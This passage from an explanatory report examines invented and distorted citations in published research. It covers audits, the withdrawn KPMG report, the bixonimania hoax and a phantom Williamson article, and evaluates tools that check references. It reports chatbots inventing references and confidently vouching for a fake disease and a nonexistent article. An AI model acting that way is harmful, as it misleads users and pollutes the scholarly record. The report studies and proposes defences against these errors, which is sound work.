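Smaller counts show the same pattern. In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the detection company GPTZero had found more than 100 invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that confirmed cases at the main conference for research on teaching computer science rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

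### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates have ranged from 0.004% of references to 17%, but the 17% was a mistake. In the first version of the preprint *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and treated this as evidence of widespread fabrication. İlter has since withdrawn the figure. The software had added extra text to the end of valid identifiers, which made them fail, and had extracted no references from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references that İlter first labelled phantoms was fabricated.

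İlter then repeated the audit using the authors' original source files instead of PDFs and checked the doubtful cases by hand. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers. Nine combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and a changed title or venue. The table compares this result with the other audits.

| Audit | Texts | What counts as invented | Share of references | Share of papers, 2025 |
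|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit, as described by CIDRAP | Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | Title in no database, among references with an identifier | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight computing conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Untraceable work | 0.03% | 1.6%, including wrong details |
| İlter | 50 survey papers on language models | Fabrication confirmed by hand | 0.14% | not given |
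| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Four collections, August 2025 | Excess of unmatched titles | 0.21% to 1.91% | not given |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Four computing conferences | Missing work or very wrong authors | Usually under 1% | About 5% with two or more, at two conferences |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers | Work that does not seem to exist | not given | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | Missing work, or several wrong details | not given | 2.6% |
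| Bienz and colleagues | Four other computing conferences | Missing or reworded title | not given | 3.7% |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different periods. The Lancet audit's 0.004% is an average that includes 2023, when fabricated references were still rare. Papers in that audit had about 39 checked references each, so the late 2025 rate of 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references.

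That is about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same library a few months earlier. The field is the same and the period nearly so, which leaves the method to explain the gap. The Lancet audit could find only invented references with an identifier, so its figure is almost certainly too low for all references. Zhao and colleagues counted any excess of titles they couldn't match, which can include real works with altered titles, so their figure may be somewhat too high.

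Rates also differ by field. SSRN's rate was about seven times PubMed Central's when both were measured the same way, though SSRN holds preprints and PubMed Central mostly holds peer-reviewed articles.

Checking flagged references by hand also changes the count greatly. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of the 2,530 references their software flagged, and *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 of 464. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 10% of papers with at least one flagged reference, and in 5% of those with exactly one. An audit that counted every flag as a fabrication could report three to fifteen times the true number.

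### The KPMG report

No comparable counts exist for business writing, but GPTZero checked the 45 references in a report that the accounting firm KPMG published in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. It found that only five accurately pointed to real sources, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Financial Times also verified errors in the report.

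City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes the titles of the other 40 references as fake. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, in which many of them look more like distortions. Of the 40, 28 used real organisations or articles but had reworded titles and invented details, and the other 12 were too vague to verify.

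The false claims in the text did more harm than the references. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report said about their use of AI, and KPMG withdrew it. The report also said the airline Emirates had a chatbot that could change bookings by itself. According to InternetUA, the real product was an assistant from 2023 that could not do this. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, which is plausible given their pattern, but the company sells software that detects AI-written text and so has an interest in that conclusion.

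A reader who checked only whether the references existed would have missed such claims. These claims are also more likely to spread, because writers can repeat a striking example about Emirates without copying the reference.

### From tests to print

Models invented about half of their references in two large tests, yet invented references make up well under 1% of the total in most published collections. Authors take most of their references from databases, colleagues and their own reading. They also discard some of a model's suggestions, and editors reject some of the papers that contain the rest. As a rough approximation,

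share in print = *m* × *f* × *k*

where *m* is the share of references that authors ask a model to supply from memory, *f* is the share of those that the model invents, and *k* is the share of inventions that nobody catches. Suppose that models invent 35% of such references, the rate for the 2026 models in the biomedical test, and that half of the inventions get through. PubMed Central's 0.27% would then mean that about 1.5% of references came from a model's memory. If only a tenth got through, the figure would be about 8%. A low rate in print can therefore result from little use of models or from a lot of checking.

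Evidence from submitted manuscripts suggests that checking keeps some invented references out of print. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in manuscripts that publishers are screening as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told them she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references.

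Invented references are also far rarer than references that misreport a real source. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were invented. The rate of quotation errors in medical articles is 16.9%, about 60 times as high, and the rate of major errors is 8.0%, about 30 times as high.

Quotation errors showed no clear change over four decades, while invented references went from almost none to more than 100,000 a year in about three years. Invented references are also easier to detect, because a database search can reveal them, while finding a quotation error requires reading the source. If authors respond by checking only that a work exists, they may replace an invented reference with a real one they have not read. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 17.3% of researchers who used AI tools had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text.

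## False claims traced through language models

Researchers and journalists have traced a few false claims from their origin through language models and into published papers. Three of the best documented are a meaningless laboratory term, an invented eye disease and an article that its supposed author never wrote. Both models and published papers repeated all three, but nobody seems to have proved that any of the papers took the claim from a model.

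### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way of imaging very small structures. No technique called "vegetative electron microscopy" exists, so a paper that claims to have used it contains a mistake. This makes the phrase easier to trace than a number, which could be right in one paper and wrong in another.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper on waste water. The chemist commented on it that November on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research. Magazinov found more examples and suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959. The article had "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite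 "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that ignored the gap between the columns would have joined them.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this error in digital copies of two articles from the 1950s. They also found a second possible origin in a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The publisher MDPI later changed the phrase in another article to "scanning electron microscopy", which is consistent with this explanation.

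The phrase may therefore have arisen twice. The Iranian authors could have written it themselves or got it from translation software, without having seen the 1950s articles. They probably didn't get it from a language model, since capable ones hardly existed at the time.

Snoswell and colleagues then tested which models had learned the phrase by giving each one snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

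This is good evidence that the models inherited the phrase. But a snippet from a paper that contains an error is unusually likely to prompt that error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would introduce the phrase when a chemist asks for help with a new methods section.

It is much less certain that language models put the phrase into published papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, and it had become more common in the 2020s, when models that could produce it were available. However, most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran, where the translation error could have recurred. The 2022 paper also matched an advertisement on the messaging service Telegram that offered authorship for sale, so it may have come from a paper mill that reused old text. Magazinov suspects that a model wrote the phrase and a network of fraudsters then plagiarised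 the result. Drafts or chat records could show how the phrase got into the papers, but none have come to light.

Publishers responded inconsistently. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper, mainly over wider problems such as compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper's use of the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. A program that screens new articles for signs of fraud now flags the phrase.

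### Bixonimania

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease to see whether language models would repeat it. They described "bixonimania" in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The disease supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens.

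Anyone who read the preprints should have noticed that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is entirely made up. AI Central's *Bixonimania* adds that the author's university does not exist and that "-mania" is a suffix for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases.

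Chatbots were repeating the claim by April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Some of the questions that prompted these answers named bixonimania, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

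The answers to questions that didn't name the disease are much better evidence that the models had picked up the hoax. Chatbots often accept an unfamiliar medical term because the user mentions it, as they did with the invented blood test "serum neurostatin". But a chatbot is very unlikely to come up with the word "bixonimania" unless it has learned or retrieved it.

The April answers more likely came from retrieval than from training, because the first blog posts appeared in March and developers usually need far longer than a few weeks to train and release a new model. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes a model's answers, and AI Central describes the preprints as passing into training data. Later models could also have learned about the disease that way.

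The claim reached a medical journal that November. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with more severe darkening reported more screen time. In discussing this result, the article called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", and cited one of the preprints.

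It is unclear whether a person or a model found that reference. AI Central reports that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile references without checking them. The reference gives the preprint's title and web address, so it probably came from a search rather than a model's memory. But an author who searched for dark circles and blue light could have found the preprint as easily as a chatbot. Whoever found it evidently didn't read it carefully, because even the title includes the phrase "an r-BS design".

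The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". It doesn't mention AI, and it records that the authors disagreed with the decision.

The preprint server has removed both fake papers. After Nature published an account of the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. The corrections may come from web search rather than retraining, since a search for bixonimania now returns many articles about the hoax.

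### The claim of 40 million diagnoses

In May 2026, a viral thread added a phantom statistic to the story, claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. AI Central traced the number to OpenAI's estimate of daily ChatGPT use for health questions, which is unrelated to the disease. The thread also cited a finding that chatbots gave misleading health answers nearly half the time, but left out that the researchers had designed their questions to provoke bad answers.

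An article on a nursing website, *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, suggests how the two facts could have been merged. It follows its account of the hoax with a heading about the more than 40 million people who use ChatGPT for health information. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for the number of people who received the false diagnosis. The article's own headline puts that number in the "thousands". An accurate count would require OpenAI's records of conversations.

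AI Central also made mistakes in its correction. It first described the 40 million as people and later as queries, although one person can ask several questions. It blamed the journal's peer reviewers for citing the preprints, though the authors had cited them, and wrongly said that the retraction came nearly two years after publication. All of these errors could have occurred without a language model, though a model could have helped to write any of these texts.

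### The article Ben Williamson never wrote

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, came across a manuscript that cited a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reposts part of a blog post in which Williamson describes searching for the title. He found a second version of the citation, dated 2022, that named a different journal and listed as co-author Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work.

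In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025), the librarian Aaron Tay reports that the article had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some came from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay thinks people may have started the error. But he warns that these papers came from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. The 2019 date is especially doubtful, because a paper from that year could not have cited an article dated 2021 or 2022. The paper may have cited a version with an earlier date, or Google Scholar may have grouped different references together.

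Tay's test is the clearest record of a model passing on the false reference. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, the chatbot answered confidently that it existed and gave a web page as evidence. The page belonged to another journal and only cited the article. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

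Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* summarises a later study of this reference, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* The study drew on 137 papers and found that the invented references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of the references were duplicates.

That share is low if people mainly copied the reference from one another. Simkin and Roychowdhury's method classes about three-quarters of the misprinted references to a famous 1973 physics paper as copies. The greater variety here suggests that models generated many versions independently from the same elements. Some of the duplicates could be separate inventions too. In the ten AI-written essays on the subject that the study examined, 9.2% of the references were invented, and one exactly matched the most common version of the non-existent article.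 The model may have retrieved that reference or generated it again.

Many of the article's 43 citations may have come directly from a model rather than from earlier citations, so the count may not show how far a single mistake spread. In March 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* still described the article as having a "life of its own".

Even a reference to a nonexistent work does not prove that a model wrote it. For Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026), investigators contacted researchers whose references had the right authors, journal and page numbers but the wrong title. Technical problems, including errors in reference management software, had caused several of the wrong titles. Sakai and colleagues found a scholarly database entry for an entirely invented paper, and another paper that cited it. An author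 who trusts such an entry can import the false reference without using AI.

According to Tay, chatbots usually can't read Google Scholar's entries for missing works because the site blocks automated visitors. But library catalogues and reference managers reproduce the details. Some publishing platforms turn each reference into a library link that opens what looks like a normal catalogue record, with an option to order a copy.

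### Selection and the missing comparison

Researchers chose these cases because the claims spread, so the cases are little help in estimating how often a model's errors spread. Most invented references probably don't. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, for example, models hardly ever repeated fabrications that were already in print.

The cases also do not show how far the claims would have spread without models. People can spread a false reference widely by themselves. MetaFilter's *The mystery of the phantom reference* quotes Anne-Wil Harzing's account of a reference that Elsevier made up to illustrate its preferred format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a large citation index, cited it as a real work. Some authors may have just left the example in a template, but the total still far exceeds the 43 citations that Tay found for Williamson's missing article, and the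 error predates chatbots.

A version of the bixonimania experiment could compare how false claims spread with and without language models. Researchers could invent 40 terms, publish similar pages about each, and choose 20 at random to hide from search engines' AI features and from the programs that collect training data. People could still find all 40. If the visible terms later appeared in more new texts than the hidden ones, the difference would be an estimate of the models' contribution. The terms would have to be harmless, since bixonimania ended up in a medical article. The researchers would also need to wait years to measure any effect of training, and other websites might copy the hidden pages.

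### A calculation of spread

A simple calculation shows why a model's error rate is not enough to determine amplification, the extra copies of a claim that exist because of models. For each existing copy,

new copies = *n* × *q* × *p*

where *n* is how many times people or models draw on that copy in a given period, *q* is the chance that they repeat the claim without correcting it, and *p* is the chance that somebody publishes the repetition.

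Suppose that 50 people draw on a web page that contains a phantom statistic. If 30% of them repeat the number uncorrected and 1% of those repetitions are published in print or online, the page leads to 50 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.15 new published copies. Now suppose that a model draws on the page for 5,000 answers and repeats the number in 5% of them. If 1% of those repetitions are also published, the page leads to 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.5 new published copies, although the model is one-sixth as likely as a person to repeat the number each time.

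A result below 1 means the claim dies out unless people keep reintroducing it. At 0.15, 100 copies lead to 15 new ones, and those lead to about two more. At 2.5, 100 copies would lead to 250 and then 625.

These inputs are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. The third row of the table assumes that users publish only one in a thousand of the model's repetitions. The fourth assumes that users take the number for granted in their questions, and uses a repetition rate of 60%.

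| Case | Times drawn on | Repeated uncorrected | Repetitions published | New copies per existing copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Model | 5,000 | 5% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Model, answers rarely published | 5,000 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Model, number assumed in the question | 5,000 | 60% | 1% | 30 |

Researchers have measured only one of the three inputs, the chance that a chatbot repeats a false claim without correcting it. They have done so for claims such as the brain myths that Richter and colleagues tested on chatbots, but no similar figures seem to exist for phantom statistics. AI companies could estimate from their records how often a model draws on a particular page, but they don't appear to have published these figures. The share of chatbot answers that people publish is also unknown.

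The calculation can't predict growth for long, because interest in a subject doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages about it. If users ask 5,000 relevant questions in total and 100 pages contain the number, the model draws on each page only 50 times on average. Each page then produces 0.025 new copies and all 100 still produce 2.5, so the number of copies would rise by the same small amount each period instead of multiplying. Rapid growth is therefore most plausible for a new claim with few copies, such as bixonimania in 2024.

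To measure amplification, we also have to subtract from the new copies those that people would have made without the model. If all 5,000 users would otherwise have read the page and repeated the number 30% of the time, they would have produced 15 new copies, so the model's 2.5 would be a large reduction. If none would have looked for the information, all 2.5 copies are extra. With these inputs, the model increases the number of copies only if fewer than one in six of its users would otherwise have read the page.

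### Model output as training data

Text that a model writes can become input for later answers through retrieval or training. Retrieval can happen as soon as a search engine lists the page. For example, ChatGPT vouched for Williamson's article because a journal had cited it. Sakai and colleagues warn that AI research agents, which fetch references from databases automatically, could make the problem larger and more complex. The training route takes months or years, because a developer has to collect the text and build a new model.

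The best-known work on training language models on model-generated text is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small model on text from Wikipedia, trained the next version on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content and eventually produced repetitive nonsense, a decline the researchers called *model collapse*. Keeping 10% of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

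Developers don't normally throw away human text each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaced the old. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded about 1.64 (π²/6) times its first-round value. Accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with language models. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proved for another simplified setting that even a small fraction of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

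These results concern the general quality of a model, and a fluent, capable model can still repeat a phantom statistic. For a single false claim, the outcome depends on whether the model repeats it more or less often than its training text does. Take the earlier example of 100 human sentences about the average attention span, 80 of which give the figure of eight seconds. Suppose that a model trained on them adds another 100 sentences to the web:

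- If the model matches the frequencies in its training text, it adds 80 false sentences. The number of copies doubles to 160, but their share stays at 80%, so the next model learns roughly the same thing.
- If the model always gives the most common answer, it adds 100. The share rises to 90%, and the next model has even less reason to say anything else.
- If post-training has taught the model to correct the claim 95% of the time, it adds five. There are then 85 copies among 200 sentences, and the share falls to 42.5%.

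Feedback can therefore spread a correction as well as an error. Spreading the error is a particular risk for claims with few published corrections. The number of copies of a claim can also rise while their share of the text falls.

Tay doubts that models learn fabricated references in training and repeat them, because each reference makes up too small a share of the data to influence a model reliably. The biomedical test supports this. But GPT-3 learned "vegetative electron microscopy" even though the phrase must have been very rare in its training text. The difference may lie partly in the prompts, because Snoswell and colleagues gave the models the words that surrounded the error. A model may reproduce a rare falsehood only when a user supplies a very similar context.

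### Corrections at scale

Because a language model has many users, its corrections can spread widely, as its errors do. A person who plans to repeat a famous myth may ask a chatbot about it first and learn that it is false. In the direct tests of brain myths, chatbots made fewer mistakes than teachers usually do. If those users would otherwise have relied on friends, colleagues or the first web page they found, the model probably prevents more repetitions of false claims than it causes.

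A developer can also change a model's answer for all its users at once. When people have learned a false number from a magazine, a correction reaches only those who happen to see it. Time's article still credited Microsoft with the eight-second figure in 2026. Chatbots changed their answers about bixonimania soon after one prominent article about the hoax, and anyone who asked them afterwards could get the corrected answer without having seen the article.

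An error can also survive several generations of models. "Vegetative electron microscopy" persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and appeared in a competitor's model. Snoswell and colleagues argue that such errors are nearly impossible to remove, because training datasets are enormous and developers keep their contents secret. Deleting every page that contains the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

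A developer can change what a model tells users without removing every copy of an error. Explanations of the error give later models another way to continue the text, and retrieval can supply a correction that the model never learned. Snoswell and colleagues tested models that predate most coverage of the phrase, so newer ones may handle it better.

Updating a model doesn't alter reports and papers that users have already published, or copies that people have downloaded to their own computers. A bad update also reaches every user at once. Somebody also has to notice an error before an update can fix it. A chemist recognised that the microscopy term was nonsense, Osmanovic Thunström knew that she had invented the disease, and Williamson knew what he had written. Few people who encounter a phantom statistic are as well placed to recognise it.

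## What reduces these errors

Taking references directly from a database prevents most invented ones and takes little effort. Distortions are harder to catch because someone has to compare the claim with its source, and automated detectors still miss many errors in papers written by people. The most reliable way to correct an inherited error is to trace the claim back to its data, which people still do mostly by hand.

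### Database lookup while writing

Many researchers store references in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for the author, title, year and other details. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers. Each request gave the title and at least the first author. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no mistakes. Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

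The researchers then added clibib, a small free program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the stored record without using a model. In one design, the model could call the program during its search. In the other, the model wrote its entry first, then corrected it against the record the program fetched. The table shows the share of fields that were correct.

| Model | Web search only | Lookup during the search | Lookup, then correction |
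|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |
| All three | 83.6% | not tested | 91.5% |

With lookup followed by correction, the share of error-free entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This design introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for lookup during the search.

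The comparison probably overstates the advantage of lookup followed by correction. That design's program searched with each paper's own web address or DOI, apparently taken from the test's records, while in lookup during the search the model had to find the identifier itself. This could explain why the first design fixed 57% of the details that GPT-5 had taken from the wrong work and the second fixed 15%. An author who has the paper open could expect similar results because they also have its DOI, which they would lack if they were asking a model to suggest a source.

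The requests named 931 real papers, so the test measured citation errors more than fabricated references. When clibib found no record, the model kept its original entry. That is sensible for a paper known to exist, but it would leave an invented reference in place.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a system that runs experiments and writes papers. The system's writing model never composes references from memory. Another model writes six to ten search queries, and an ordinary program runs them in Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count and keeps 8 to 15 papers with complete records. A model can hardly invent an entry under this rule. However, the ranking favours papers that are already famous, and a paper with a genuine record may still not support the sentence that cites it. As a last resort, the program also searches Google Scholar, which lists some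 works that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

A model can also corrupt a correct record while copying it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by exporting records from the database without passing them through the model. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 82.7% of entries exported this way were perfect, though the user has to pick the right record. This figure is not directly comparable with their own 78.3% because the two studies used different papers.

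Another check, which needs no database, is to ask the model indirect questions about a reference several times, such as who wrote it, and compare the answers. Invented details tend to vary between attempts. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, this check reduced the share of false references by 20% to 30%, much less than a database lookup should achieve.

### Checking manuscripts before peer review

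Editors can run similar lookups on a finished manuscript. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program that retrieves possible matches for each reference from scholarly databases and uses a language model to compare them with it. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which presents a checker called CiteTracer, criticises earlier tools for giving only yes-or-no verdicts, with no category for references they could not resolve. A reference to an obscure report may be genuine even if no database lists it.

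A checker's usefulness also depends on how rare the error is. If *r* is the share of references with the error, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Suppose that 0.3% of references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 references, it would flag 294 of the 300 fabricated ones and 1,994 of the 99,700 genuine ones. Only about 13% of the flagged references would be fabricated, even though the checker would judge 98% of all references correctly.

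| Where the checker is used | Share with the error | Sensitivity | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references in published papers | 0.3% | 98% | 2% | 13% |
| Invented references in manuscripts, if ten times as common | 3% | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| A test set in which 31% of references are fabricated | 31% | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| Quotation errors in medical articles | 16.9% | 80% | 10% | 62% |

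The third row matches CiteAudit, a test set for reference checkers that contains 6,475 real and 2,967 fabricated references, according to *MuninAI* (2026). A checker that scores very well on such a test could still be wrong about most of the references it flags in published papers. The second row shows why editors should check references before peer review, since Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in manuscripts as in published work.

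A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for well-indexed papers. In the BibTeX test, 11.1% of single lookups returned nothing, but only 2.1% of entries still had no record after repeated attempts. The papers in that test came from 40 well-known journals and conferences. Reference lists with many books, government reports or workshop papers would produce more false alarms, and their authors would have to defend their references more often.

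Even at 2%, false alarms would affect most authors. An article cites about 45 others on average, according to *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024). If false alarms were random, about 60% of error-free reference lists of that length would have at least one. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would raise the share of flags that are correct from 13% to 88%, but two programs that search the same databases are not independent. A person has to check the flagged references before anyone accuses an author.

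### arXiv's suspensions

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included invented references and a chatbot's offer to make changes, left in the text. The Next Web described the ban as the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform.

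Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) made the rule sound as if any error or biased passage written by a model could lead to a ban. Under Dietterich's statement, authors are responsible for such content but are banned only if there is evidence that they did not check it. A wrong year in a genuine reference would not normally lead to a ban.

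Dietterich announced the penalty on X instead of on a formal arXiv page, as Tay points out. He said at first that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's submissions only if they had passed peer review elsewhere. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a more flexible rule to CERN Courier (2026). He said that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the condition after three such papers.

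arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main penalty to the collaboration, though it might still suspend the person who submitted the paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that some authors had even added a collaboration to a paper without telling it.

Software chooses which papers get closer scrutiny. On X, Dietterich described it as "a standard LLM detection algorithm" and agreed that the process could be biased. If the software responds mainly to writing style, it could miss invented references in a paper with human-written prose and single out authors who used a model only to improve their English. According to TechSpot, moderators confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban. This should prevent many wrongful bans, but it won't catch papers the software misses.

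arXiv does not seem to have published the number of suspensions, or any comparison of invented references before and after May, so the deterrent effect is unknown. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but told Times Higher Education that it might be impossible to police at scale.

Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and that moderators are struggling to keep up. Avasthi (2026) reports 40,363 submissions and almost 9,000 support tickets for September. At 45 references each, those submissions would contain about 1.8 million references. The checker in the first row of the table would flag about 5,300 fabricated references and 36,000 genuine ones, or roughly one flagged reference per submission.

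Since October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions a month. This reduces the moderators' work but also restricts authors whose references are sound. Better software might help, but Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the main difficulty is testing and deploying tools, because they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt.

### Links to exact passages

A system can make distortions easier to notice by linking each claim to a passage instead of a whole document. A reader can then compare the claim with that passage, and an ordinary program can confirm that quoted words appear in the source.

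*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* reports that on ALCE, an older test of long answers with citations, the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. It also describes methods that improve on such results, including further training, which raised one measure of citation quality by 34.1 points, and rewriting unsupported claims until a source supports every sentence. When Goo and colleagues had models cite passages from scientific papers, between 3% and 18% of the citations failed, depending on the judge.

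A very short passage can leave out the source of a number. A system that quoted only "8 seconds" from Microsoft's attention-span report would omit the report's credit to Statistic Brain. Passages that contain numbers should therefore include any credit lines and notes.

### Detectors of quotation errors

Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes time and often expertise, as *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (2024) points out. An accurate detector would save reviewers much of this work.

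Sarol and colleagues tested detectors on 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical papers. Life sciences students had compared each citation with its source and found a problem in 39.2%. That figure includes the 13.6% of citations where it was unclear what the author was citing the paper for. Most audits do not use this category, and without it the rate would be 25.6%. Agreement between the students was only fair, with a kappa of 0.31 in the second round of training, so some of the labels the detectors had to match are doubtful.

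The researchers' best detector searched the cited paper for the 20 most relevant sentences, then classified the citation as accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught and has a maximum of 1. The detector averaged 0.52 over the three categories and scored 0.43 on inaccurate citations. The search step found only about half of the sentences the students marked as relevant. When the researchers supplied the right sentences, the average rose to 0.75, so finding the evidence is much of the difficulty.

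GPT-4, tested in February 2024, correctly passed 90% of accurate citations but scored only 0.09 on inaccurate ones. Its published scores imply that about 72% of the citations it passed were accurate, compared with about 64% of all the citations, so a pass was only weak evidence of accuracy. The same scores imply that it caught roughly 40% of all errors, well below the 80% sensitivity in the table, which is a target. It also wrongly flagged 10% of accurate citations. If it performed equally well on medical articles with an error rate of 16.9%, fewer than half of its flags would be right.

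Training models further to detect quotation errors helps, but less on real papers than on simplified claims. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B for this task. Its average F1 was 87% on SciFact, a collection of single scientific claims paired with abstracts. On 222 citations from real journal articles, its average F1 was 51%, compared with 53% for SciBERT, a much smaller and older model.

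The scores for unsupported or partly supported citations in the journal articles were lower still, at 24% for the trained Qwen model and 29% for SciBERT. Qwen scored 86% on sound citations, but a program that approved every citation would score about the same if three-quarters of them were sound, as they were in the audit that supplied the articles.

Before the extra training, the Qwen model tended to approve any claim on the same subject as its source. For example, it accepted the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months of age, although the abstract contained neither "90%" nor "6 months". The trained model rejected the claim. This kind of training could help catch phantom statistics that do not appear in the cited source.

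Neither study tested a leading model from 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. But some errors would be hard for any detector to catch. For example, *MuninAI* states that Rao and Callison-Burch found the DOI to be consistently the worst field in BibTeX entries. In their results, the issue number was worse than the DOI for all three models, at 72.0% correct overall compared with 75.5%. However, they mention in their discussion that earlier studies found DOIs the least accurate. A detector that retrieved that sentence but not the table could easily approve the claim.

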